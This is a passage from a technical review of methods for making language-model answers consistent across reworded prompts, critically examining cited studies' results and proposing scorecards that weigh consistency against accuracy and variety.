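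Voting over the test wordings can overstate the benefit, because every wording then receives the same winning answer and disagreement is zero by construction. In a fair test, the system receives one test wording at a time, writes its own paraphrases and takes a vote among the resulting answers. The evaluator then compares the winning answers across test wordings.

The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion about whether majority voting improves accuracy. On GSM8K, the school maths problems, voting was less accurate than the original wording for 12 of the 13 models that Faghih and colleagues tested, but 2 to 5 points more accurate than the average over all wordings for every model. Users don't type the benchmark's exact words, so the average is the better baseline for them. However, some of the gain may come from outvoting faulty paraphrases, and the votes were probably counted over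 answers already graded right or wrong, which a system without an answer key can't do.

Votes also need a way to match answers, which is hard for long text. de Mijolla and colleagues avoid the problem by combining the wordings at every token. If Pᵢ(t) is the probability of token t under wording i, the model draws its next token from

Q(t) = [P₁(t) × P₂(t) × … × Pₙ(t)]^(1/n) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. If "Canberra" has a probability of 0.9 under one wording and 0.4 under another, and "Sydney" takes the rest, the combined probability of "Canberra" is 0.71. A plain average would give 0.65, but the team found that averaging sometimes picked tokens that only some of the wordings supported, which made the text worse. Across four models, combining the wordings raised the similarity between answers to reworded requests by just 0.2 to 1.3 points out of 100. It also multiplies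 the computation, because the model has to process every wording.

### Self-paraphrasing

Self-paraphrasing needs only one reply. The prompt tells the model to write several paraphrases of the question, use them to understand what the user wants, and then give a single answer. Faghih and colleagues tried this on part of SimpleQA and report that it improved performance for six of seven models. The table below gives the full results in percent, with the last column calculated from the other figures.

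| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 9.2 → 12.3 | 39.5 → 68.2 | 51.3 → 19.4 | 19 → 15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4 → 41.8 | 50.0 → 50.2 | 10.6 → 8.0 | 44 → 45 |
| GPT-4o | 20.9 → 18.4 | 25.5 → 18.9 | 53.6 → 62.7 | 45 → 49 |
| Llama-3 8B | 4.0 → 5.8 | 39.2 → 54.0 | 56.7 → 40.2 | 9 → 10 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.0 → 2.0 | 3.7 → 10.8 | 95.3 → 87.2 | 21 → 16 |
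| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5 → 1.1 | 2.4 → 21.8 | 97.2 → 77.1 | 17 → 5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.7 → 4.0 | 48.3 → 76.3 | 49.0 → 19.7 | 5 → 5 |

Correct answers rose for six models, but for five of them wrong answers rose far more, because the models declined fewer questions. GPT-3.5-turbo gained about nine wrong answers for every additional correct one. Only GPT-4.1 gained correct answers with almost no increase in wrong ones. GPT-4o, the one model counted as a failure in the headline result, gave fewer wrong answers and was right more often when it answered. For most of the models, self-paraphrasing seems to have changed how often they guessed rather than how well they could retrieve facts.

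The experiment also can't show that variance fell, because Faghih's team didn't measure disagreement again with the self-paraphrasing prompt. To do so, they would need to run that prompt on every wording in a paraphrase set and compare the final answers.

Having a model rewrite a request before answering can make its answers worse. In *Same Question, Different Words*, Fu and Barez (2025) tested this with small models and measured their win rate, which is how often a judge preferred their replies to GPT-4's. Averaged over all wordings, the win rate fell from 15.4% to 6.7% for Llama 3 8B and from 12.6% to 7.4% for Mistral 7B. A model that misreads a request can include the misreading in its rewrite and then answer the altered request.

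### A hundred runs of one prompt

*Toward Epistemic Stability* (Freeman, Kicklighter et al., 2026) tested five prompt methods meant to make output more repeatable in industrial work, such as diagnosing an air-conditioning fault. GPT-5 wrote the answers at a temperature of 0.7, then judged whether each method's answer was better or worse than an answer to the plain prompt.

| Method | What it does | Better, same, worse (%) |
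|---|---|---|
| Repeat until stable | Asks again until two answers in a row are similar, then returns the last one | 75, 18, 7 |
| Extract, then write | Lists the facts in the request, then writes from the list alone | 34, 25, 41 |
| Separate roles | Uses four calls, for the cause, the severity, the repair and the report | 80, 19, 1 |
| Enriched data | Adds normal ranges, fault thresholds and links between parts to the sensor data | 100, 0, 0 |
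| Glossary | Defines the abbreviations used in the field | 77, 22, 1 |

Each percentage comes from 100 runs of one prompt with the same wording, so it doesn't measure robustness to paraphrase. The verdicts don't measure run-to-run variation either, because all 100 answers could beat the plain prompt's answers and still name different faults. The runs also cover only one task, so they can't show how a method performs on other faults, as Freeman and colleagues acknowledge.

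The first method's 75% also casts doubt on the judge. That method returns a later answer to the same prompt, and the baseline is the first answer. If the second answer already matches the first, the two are interchangeable, and the judge should rate the later one "better" and "worse" equally often. Longer sequences could favour the later answer a little, but hardly by 75 to 7. One of the judge's comments mentions "the Method response", so the judge may have been shown which answer was which.

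A simpler explanation for the perfect score with enriched data is that the extra fields gave the model facts that the plain prompt lacked, so the two prompts were not rewordings of the same question. Adding such facts is often a good idea, but a tester should attribute the improvement to better information rather than to lower variance.

The second method failed because its list of facts often left out requirements such as monitoring and documentation, and the final answer then omitted them too. When Freeman's team passed the original request along with the list, eight of ten answers were better than the baseline. Anyone who has a model reword or condense a request should probably keep the original in the prompt.

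For a more useful analysis, a scorer could extract the diagnosed fault from each saved answer to the air-conditioning prompt and compare how often pairs of answers agree with and without the method. Writing the request in ten ways and running each version ten times would then separate the effect of wording from random variation between runs.

### Training on the majority answer

Methods that change the model itself require no extra computation when it answers. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on its own majority vote. It uses 11 sets of classification questions, such as whether one statement follows from another or which ending fits a story. Each set has 4 to 15 templates that reword the task but keep the content the same.

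The model first answers an item under all V templates. If more than half produce the same label c*, training minimises

loss = −(λ/V) Σᵥ log P(c* | xᵥ) + alignment

where xᵥ is the item in template v and λ is a weight. The sum makes the majority label more likely under every template. The alignment term takes the templates that chose c* most confidently and pulls the probabilities under the other templates towards theirs. Items without a majority are skipped. Training needs no answer key, though the team did use labelled questions to choose which version of each trained model to keep.

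The table shows results for Qwen2.5 3B, a small open-weight model. Agreement is measured between pairs of templates. F1 here uses the same formula as the word-overlap score, but with labels instead of words, and ranges from 0 to 100. The score is high only if the model finds most cases of each label and is usually right when it assigns one.

| Question set | Agreement | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 50.9 → 77.0 | 35.4 → 70.3 |
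| ANLI, round 1 (does one statement follow from another?) | 52.3 → 78.9 | 39.2 → 58.4 |
| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 74.3 → 75.2 | 42.4 → 41.7 |
| WiC (whether a word has the same sense twice) | 85.0 → 87.0 | 11.5 → 10.0 |
| Average of all 11 | 66.9 → 78.5 | 47.5 → 56.5 |

Agreement rose by an average of 11.62 percentage points, which the paper writes as 11.62%. This is a relative increase of 17%, and disagreement fell by 35% in relative terms. The standard deviation of F1 across templates fell from 10.0 to 6.7 points. Llama 3.2 3B improved by similar amounts, with average gains of 14.2 points in agreement and 8.0 points in F1.

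Most of the improvement comes from the vote. Without the alignment term, Hejabi and colleagues still measured gains of 11.7 points in agreement and 8.4 in F1, so the term added about half a point of F1 and nothing to agreement.

Training a model on its majority labels also reinforces the mistakes in them, as can happen when a retrieval system is trained to be consistent with its own outputs. The untrained Qwen model produced a majority label for 93.9% of validation items, but those labels had an F1 of only 59.5. They were least reliable on WSC, WiC and one other dataset. After training, both models were more consistent but less accurate on WiC, where Llama's F1 fell from 35.4 to 29.8. A developer can predict this outcome by checking the accuracy of a sample of majority labels before training.

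Hejabi's team trained on some templates and tested on the rest, using four question sets. They report that both agreement and F1 improved on the held-out templates. Part of this evidence is weaker than it looks because the discussion cites a result for training on 15 ANLI templates. Each ANLI set has only 15, so the training must have included the five held out for testing. The runs with five or ten training templates are fair tests, and for ANLI's third round the paper mentions a small decrease at ten.

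Models trained on one question set also improved on others. Agreement rose in 64 of 80 combinations, and the average change across all 80 was a gain of 7.5 points. The three sets where training had worked worst were used only for testing, so a developer who picked a training set at random might see a smaller gain. All these templates change the text around a question, not the question itself, so the effect on paraphrased questions remains untested.

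### Training a model to paraphrase first

Choi paraphrased the training questions that come with the RoParQ benchmark. There are 2,194 on general knowledge and 4,998 on maths, each in its original wording and in paraphrases. Training uses ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model more likely to produce the words of an example reply. In these replies, the model restates the question in its own words, checks that the same option is still correct, and gives the answer with brief reasoning.

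XParaCon's logarithmic scale makes the results hard to compare, so this table converts them to the mean standard deviation of accuracy across wordings, in percentage points. Lower values mean more consistent accuracy.

| Model and subject | Standard deviation | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 22.0 → 16.2 | 78.1 → 79.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 26.4 → 20.1 | 73.8 → 68.5 |
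| Mistral 7B, general knowledge | 15.8 → 13.8 | 69.7 → 73.5 |
| Mistral 7B, maths | 15.1 → 16.3 | 34.4 → 40.5 |
| Qwen3 4B, general knowledge | 13.9 → 13.2 | 80.2 → 82.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, maths | 4.5 → 3.5 | 94.2 → 95.1 |

Consistency and accuracy both improved in four of the six cases. The two exceptions were on maths, where Llama became more consistent but lost 5.3 points of accuracy, and Mistral became more accurate but slightly less consistent.

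Llama's large improvement is the least trustworthy. Choi selected the questions because Llama answered them inconsistently, so almost any change to the model or its prompt would make it look steadier on them. The questions weren't selected for inconsistency in Mistral or Qwen, and those models' standard deviations changed by at most two points.

The comparison also changes both the training and the prompt, since the tuned models were prompted to write a paraphrase before the answer and the untuned models received an ordinary prompt. Running the untuned models with the new prompt would show how much the training added. On general knowledge, the required format puts the answer before the reasoning, so the model writes a paraphrase but no visible check before choosing an option.

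Choi's test questions are separate from the training questions, but the same two models wrote the paraphrases for both, so the gains might not carry over to wordings from real users.

### Training against artificial paraphrases

Latent adversarial paraphrasing, the method that Fu and Barez propose, needs no written paraphrases. It alters the hidden states, the numbers that represent a prompt inside the model, and treats the altered version as a stand-in for a difficult rewording. Training alternates between two steps:

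1. With the model fixed, find the largest change δ to the hidden states that hardly affects the loss J, which measures how improbable the model finds the reference reply: maximise |δ| subject to |J(δ) − J(0)| ≤ ε.
2. With δ fixed, adjust the model to make the reference reply more likely, which lowers J(δ).

The method assumes that bad paraphrases lie far from the original in the model's internal representations. Across 100 requests with ten paraphrases each, the distance to the worst paraphrase correlated only modestly (0.36) with the drop in quality. A change that leaves the loss almost the same also may not correspond to any sentence a person could write. By design, such a change barely harms the model's performance, which is odd for a method meant to prepare the model for the worst case.

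The training data were highly rated replies from UltraFeedback, a public collection of requests and answers. The test used RobustAlpaca, whose paraphrases come from GPT-4 and passed a human check, so all the test paraphrases were new to the models. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with the new method by win rate against GPT-4, in percent. The last column is the best wording's rate minus the worst's.

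| Model | Average over wordings | Worst wording | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 15.4 → 15.5 | 1.4 → 2.0 | 45.8 → 47.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 12.6 → 14.1 | 0.0 → 1.6 | 43.6 → 40.3 |
| Llama 2 13B (40 requests) | 13.2 → 14.1 | 0.0 → 4.0 | 37.0 → 33.1 |

The worst case improved for all three models, by 0.5 to 4 points, but the gap between best and worst widened for Llama 3. These differences are probably too small to trust. In a separate experiment with variants of the method, the full version scored 5.0% on the worst wording for Llama 3 8B, against 2.0% in the main results. That 3-point difference, for what appears to be the same method, model and benchmark, is larger than the gain over ordinary fine-tuning. The models also answered each wording only once, so the best and worst cases partly reflect luck.

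A narrower gap between the best and worst wordings isn't always an improvement. An older method, which trains a model to give matching output for paraphrases, cut Llama 3's gap to 34.7 points and had the highest worst-case rate, 3.1%. But the gap narrowed largely because the best wording's rate fell from 47.2% to 37.8%, and the average rate also fell, to 11.6%.

Accuracy on six standard knowledge and reasoning tests was nearly the same after adversarial training as after ordinary fine-tuning. Llama 3 averaged 60.4% and 59.9%, respectively, and Mistral averaged 58.4% and 58.7%.

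### Sharing random numbers between answers

Some unwanted variation is in style, as when one coding question gets a bare program and the next gets three paragraphs of introduction. De Mijolla and colleagues make style more consistent without training by coordinating the random draws used to generate different answers.

A computer can draw a token by adding a random number gᵢ to the log probability of each token and picking the highest total:

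choice = the token i with the largest log pᵢ + gᵢ

If the random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, this sampling method picks each token with exactly its assigned probability. Normally each answer gets new random numbers, but the coordinated method reuses the same ones, so a token that gets a high number in one answer also gets it in the others.

Suppose a model starts its answer with code 60% of the time under one wording and 50% under another, and otherwise starts with prose. If the two answers are sampled independently, they start the same way 50% of the time. If they are sampled with shared random numbers, they start the same way 90% of the time, and the rate of code under each wording doesn't change. Similar answers often use the same words in different places, so a refined version of this method carries most of the random numbers over from one position to the next.

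The team tested the refined version on Mistral 7B with 20 coding questions and 20 requests for lists. The table shows how often answers to two different questions matched on a feature of style. If the features were drawn independently for each answer, two answers would be expected to match on a yes-or-no feature at least 50% of the time.

| Feature | Independent draws | Shared random numbers |
|---|---|---|
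| Starts directly with code | 50% | 73% |
| Contains code | 71% | 81% |
| Code includes comments | 71% | 80% |
| Uses Python | 67% | 73% |
| List is terse | 50% | 64% |

In a separate test on 300 requests and one rewording of each, similarity in meaning rose from 72.0 to 80.9 out of 100 for Mistral and from 85.6 to 87.4 for the chat version of Llama 3 8B. The temperature has to be lowered by about half to match this gain.

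Sharing random numbers suits style better than facts, because it leaves each answer's chance of being right unchanged but makes the answers more likely to be wrong together. Strict accuracy can then rise while average accuracy stays the same, as it can when a model repeats its first answer throughout a conversation. Comparing the answers is also less likely to expose an error.

The method also removes variety where people want it. Someone who asks again for a story about a boy and his dog would get the same story, because identical prompts always produce identical answers. A service could avoid this by drawing new random numbers whenever a user asks for another version, and keeping the old ones for the rest of the conversation. This would require control over how the model samples tokens, which users of most commercial services don't have.

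## Judging a change on all three measures together

A program that replies "Canberra" to every prompt has no output variance, so a test that measures only agreement would rank it above any model whose answers vary. Yet the program is useless for almost everything except questions about Australia's capital.

Training can produce something similar. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, trained MedGemma-4B, a small model that reads medical images, on yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. When they rewarded only matching answers to paraphrases, the model learned to answer "Yes" to everything and its accuracy fell to chance. They then used this formula:

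loss = ½[KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p)] − λ[log p(y) + log q(y)]

Here p is the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" under one wording, and q is its probabilities under the other. KL measures how far apart p and q are, y is the correct answer, and λ is a weight, set to 1. If the model always gives "yes" a probability of 99%, the first part is zero. But when the correct answer is "no", the second part is −2 ln 0.01 ≈ 9.2, a heavy penalty.

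With this formula, the share of the 158 test questions whose answer changed with the wording fell from 14.6% to 4.4%, but accuracy also fell, from 84.2% to 82.3%. On a second set of 250 questions, consistency and accuracy both improved.

Even in the better result, training may have added constant errors. Before training, 25 of the 158 answers were wrong and 23 questions had changeable answers, so between two and 25 of the wrong answers were constant errors. After training, 28 answers were wrong but only seven questions were changeable, so at least 21 of the errors were constant. If the model answered half the changeable questions wrongly under the original wording both times, constant errors rose from about 14 to about 25.

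### A 44% reduction in disagreement

Here is an invented case in which all the figures are known:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions always answered correctly | 52% | 55% |
| Factual questions with a constant error | 12% | 25% |
| Factual questions with mixed answers | 36% | 20% |
| Distinct ideas in ten answers to an open prompt | 4.1 | 2.3 |

The developer can truthfully report that disagreement fell by 44% and strict accuracy rose by three points, but 13 of the 16 points that left the mixed group moved to constant error. If mixed questions are answered correctly half the time, average accuracy fell from 52 + 18 = 70% to 55 + 10 = 65%. If the rate of correct answers on mixed questions was the same before and after the change, average accuracy fell as long as that rate was above 3/16, or about 19%.

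The remaining errors also became harder to find by comparing answers, because the share of error that was constant rose from 40% (12 of 30 points) to 71% (25 of 35).

These shares give only the net movement. A paired comparison, which follows each question through the change, could produce this table for 100 questions:

| Before | Always right after | Constant error after | Mixed after |
|---|---|---|---|
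| Always right (52) | 46 | 3 | 3 |
| Constant error (12) | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Mixed (36) | 8 | 12 | 16 |

The three questions that went from always right to always wrong deserve the closest look, because users had good reason to trust the old answers and can't tell from the new ones that they should stop.

### A limit for each target

A scorecard lists each target separately, with a limit on how much loss is acceptable. The limits below are examples. A developer has to choose the limits before seeing the results, because it is easy to decide afterwards that a five-point loss is tolerable.

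| Target | Measure | Before → after | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output variance | Disagreement rate | 36% → 20% | Must fall by at least 5 points | Pass |
| Factual grounding | Average accuracy | 70% → 65% | May fall by up to 1 point | Fail |
| Factual grounding | Constant errors | 12% → 25% | May rise by up to 1 point | Fail |
| Functional diversity | Distinct ideas in ten answers | 4.1 → 2.3 | May fall by up to 0.4 | Fail |

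A change fails if it misses any one target, even if it meets the others. Most scorecards also need a row for declined questions, because a model can reduce both disagreement and errors by refusing to answer. They need another for the quality of open-ended answers, because ten distinct ideas may all be bad.

Each result also has a margin of error, so a loss is acceptable only if its whole 95% confidence interval lies within the limit. If the interval extends past the limit, the test hasn't shown that the change is safe, even when the measured loss is small.

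This rule is stricter than asking whether a loss is statistically significant. Sadanandan and Behzadan describe accuracy as stable because the drop of 1.9 points was not significant. However, their unpaired method gives an interval from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 6. A paired calculation would probably narrow it. For example, if the model lost nine right answers and gained six, the paired interval would run from a loss of 6.7 points to a gain of 2.9. A hospital that can accept a loss of up to two points would still not know whether to adopt the model.

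Showing that a loss is small takes many questions. If one answer in ten changes between right and wrong but true average accuracy stays the same, the test needs about 2,000 questions to have an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of two percentage points. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing on each of four independent measures, it passes on all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Raising each chance to 95% brings this to 81%.

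Limits on change have two gaps. A bad model can pass by staying equally bad, so some measures also need an absolute limit, such as no more than 2% constant errors. Small losses can also add up to a large one: ten updates that each lower accuracy by one point would all pass, despite a ten-point loss in total. Comparing each update with a fixed older version, as well as with the version just before it, prevents this.

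### Why one total hides the damage

A single combined score would not show which measures improved and which got worse. In the invented case, agreement rises from 64 to 80, but accuracy falls from 70 to 65 and variety, counted as distinct ideas per hundred answers, falls from 41 to 23.

| Weights for agreement, accuracy and variety | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 58.3 | 56.0 |
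| 50%, 30%, 20% | 61.2 | 64.1 |

The change looks slightly harmful with equal weights and slightly helpful with the others. Neither total shows that constant errors doubled and the number of ideas nearly halved. With the second set of weights, a one-point gain in agreement also offsets a 1.7-point loss in accuracy, a trade that few developers would defend if they saw it stated that way.

The gains and losses may also fall on different people. Someone who asks for gift ideas and gets less variety doesn't benefit from another user's steadier factual answers. A weighted total is more useful for choosing between several changes that all stay within their limits.

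An average can hide a loss within a single target too. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, compared four ways of training a model on human preferences:

- PPO trains a separate reward model on people's choices, then trains the language model to score well on it.
- DPO learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.
- KTO learns from single answers marked as good or bad.
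- ORPO learns from pairs while continuing ordinary fine-tuning on example answers.

They started from LLaMA-7B, an open-weight model from 2023, and sampled 16 answers per prompt to measure diversity. The table shows scores out of 100 on instructions outside the training data, at a temperature of 1. The last column comes from a separate set of harmful requests. The average of the two diversity measures was calculated for this report.

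| Training | Factuality | Difference in meaning | Variety of wording | Average diversity | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning only | 60.5 | 28.8 | 76.4 | 52.6 | 58.1 |
| PPO | 58.9 | 30.2 | 76.9 | 53.6 | 17.9 |
| DPO | 66.2 | 26.1 | 78.2 | 52.2 | 11.0 |
| KTO | 66.9 | 19.5 | 80.5 | 50.0 | 28.6 |
| ORPO | 62.1 | 30.8 | 81.1 | 56.0 | 41.6 |

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, KTO reduced the difference in meaning by a third, but the average of difference in meaning and variety of wording fell by only 5% because the wording became more varied. On the other three test sets, the difference in meaning fell by less, between 4% and 16%. Janiak and colleagues notice that the methods look alike on their combined score but differ on the embedding measure. They describe the combined score as an average of three measures, but the published figures mostly match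 the average of difference in meaning and variety of wording. Half of the score is therefore variety of wording, which matters little to a user looking for ideas.

### Where accuracy and variety conflict

The comparison by Janiak and colleagues gives direct but limited evidence of a conflict between factuality and diversity. DPO and KTO had the highest factuality in the table, and both reduced diversity in meaning on all four test sets. The conflict isn't inevitable, because ORPO did slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning on both measures. But ORPO also answered far more harmful requests than DPO did, and a developer who measured only factuality and diversity might choose it without noticing the safety problem. The fine-tuned model's poor safety result is less informative, because it was the only model trained without safety data.

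"Factuality" here is the share of answers that an LLM judge rated at least as good as a reference answer on facts, so 66.9 doesn't mean that 66.9% of the answers were true. The experiment didn't reword the prompts, so it covers only two of the three measures and doesn't show whether the more factual models' answers also varied less when prompts were reworded.

Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1 caused less conflict between the measures. In models trained with ordinary fine-tuning, DPO, KTO or ORPO, the diversity score roughly tripled on two sets of instructions, while factuality changed by less than three points in either direction. Two of the published tables give different factuality scores for PPO at the low temperature, so its change is unclear. Disagreement may still have risen, and a scorecard would record that in a separate row.

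Methods for reducing false claims don't all affect creativity in the same way. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, applied three of them to programming problems and two to story writing:

- Chain of Verification has the model draft an answer, write questions that check it, answer them and revise the draft. This usually increased creativity scores, by 2% to 8% for the three models that wrote stories.
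- DoLa compares the predictions of a late layer with those of an earlier one and favours tokens that gained probability between them. It usually lowered the scores, by 2% to 8% for stories.
- Retrieval adds documents to the prompt. It had no consistent effect on the programming problems, perhaps because the documents were tutorials that didn't fit the puzzles.

These percentages are relative to scores without the method. They show that a method for reducing false claims needn't reduce variety. But neither benchmark measures factual accuracy, so the results don't show how much accuracy a developer gains for any variety lost. The scores can also overstate creativity. In programming, the score is the share of techniques that don't appear in a set of human solutions, and it doesn't require the program to work. For stories, the score counts distinct sequences of words, which can differ even when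 the plot is the same.

In *FROST*, Bharati, Shabbir and Gao (2026) try to get both reliable answers and varied reasoning from one system. A large model produces a deterministic answer, a smaller model samples alternatives, and the system selects an output based on coherence, factual grounding and novelty of meaning. On three question-answering benchmarks, they report accuracy 2 to 5 points higher than standard step-by-step prompting and 40% fewer unsupported outputs. They also report accuracy comparable to that of voting over several sampled answers, at 28% lower cost.

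*FROST* uses variety to find a better answer, so a user who wants ten ideas may gain nothing from it. The 40% reduction in unsupported outputs is relative, so it doesn't show how common they still are. On questions that have no answer, the system abstained 34% of the time, compared with 8% for the standard prompt. This is a clear improvement, but the system still answered about two-thirds of them. If every such answer counted as a false positive, the reduction would be 28%, from 92 to 66 per hundred questions, so the reported 45% reduction in false positives must be based on a different definition.

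### Four contexts for variation

Factual accuracy and variety are not the only goals that can conflict. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, sorts tasks into four contexts according to what they are for:

| Context | Goal | Preferred output |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Correct facts and reasoning | Uniform |
| Interactional | Usefulness to the user | Usually varied |
| Societal | Fair representation of people and cultures | Varied |
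| Safety | Behaviour that stays within set rules | Uniform |

Four contexts make six pairs. Dhingra gives an example or an argument for each:

| Pair | How the goals interact |
|---|---|
| Epistemic and interactional | Suppressing uncertainty to improve factuality can make creative writing duller. |
| Epistemic and societal | Leaving age and race out of a medical request avoids stereotypes but can make a diagnosis less accurate. |
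| Safety and interactional | Training for safe behaviour can also make answers more alike. |
| Safety and societal | Reward models trained for safety can penalise African American English. |
| Interactional and societal | Both favour variety, but adapting answers to a user can reinforce stereotypes. |
| Safety and epistemic | Both favour uniform answers, so progress on one can support the other. |

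The main conflicts are therefore between the two contexts that favour uniform answers and the two that favour variety. Dhingra uses earlier studies to argue for all six interactions and adds no new measurements. The framework is most useful to the scorecard as a reminder to add rows for safety and representation where they matter.

A measurement may not support everything it is cited for. Dhingra supports the first pair in the table by citing Sui (2026), *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*. Sui gave 28 models the beginnings of professional short stories, then measured how surprising the writer's next sentence was to each model compared with the model's own continuation. The writer's sentence was typically two to four times as surprising. Some of this gap is automatic, because a model tends to generate text to which it assigns high probability,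 but the gap remained on measures designed to correct for that. It was also wider in models trained to follow instructions or to reason than in base models.

The cause of the measured gap is not established, because instruction training also changes a model's tone, helpfulness and safety, and any of these could make its stories more predictable. A direct test would be to train two copies of a base model, only one with a reward for factual accuracy, and compare their stories. Surprise is different from functional diversity, since ten stories full of surprising sentences could all have the same plot.

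### Who sets the limits

One request can call for both uniform and varied output. In Dhingra's example, a person asks how to manage severe chronic pain. The facts about drug interactions and safe doses should stay the same however the person words the question, but the answer should offer a range of treatments. Dhingra says the framework does not prescribe how to resolve conflicts between goals, so someone has to decide how much loss on each goal is acceptable.

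The decision depends on what the model is for. Suppose a developer has two possible updates, and a medical information service and a brainstorming tool both consider using them. The table gives invented results and limits:

| Measure | Current model | Steadier update | More varied update | Medical service requires | Brainstorming tool requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate | 36% | 30% | 37% | A fall of at least 5 points | At most 45% |
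| Average accuracy | 70% | 73% | 68.5% | No more than a 0.5-point fall | No more than a 3-point fall |
| Constant errors | 12% | 12% | 13% | No more than a 0.5-point rise | No more than a 2-point rise |
| Distinct ideas in ten answers | 4.1 | 3.0 | 6.2 | At least 2.5 | At least 4.5 |

Only the steadier update passes for the medical service, and only the more varied one for the brainstorming tool. The two developers can reasonably set different standards, because a person looking for a party theme can reject a bad idea in seconds, but a patient usually can't tell that a dose is wrong.

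For the medical service, the developer shouldn't set the limits alone, because it benefits when the update passes. Clinicians know which errors cause harm, patients bear the consequences, and regulators may already have rules that apply. All three groups would probably reject a model with 12% constant errors whatever the update did, which is another reason to set absolute limits. The limits should also reflect how severe an error is. A wrong approval date for a drug and a wrong maximum dose each count as one constant error, so dangerous errors need a separate row with a much lower limit.

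The brainstorming tool's developer can set most limits by asking users how many ideas they read and whether they would accept a few more poor ones for more variety. But factual limits still matter when an idea includes a claim people will act on, such as the price of hiring a hall or whether a plant is safe to eat.

A company that supplies one model to both services can't choose one set of limits that suits both. It can publish the results for each measure, with the number of questions and the confidence intervals, and let each service apply its own limits. Each service would still need to test the model on its own users' requests, because a model that suggests varied party themes may suggest the same treatment to everyone with chronic pain.
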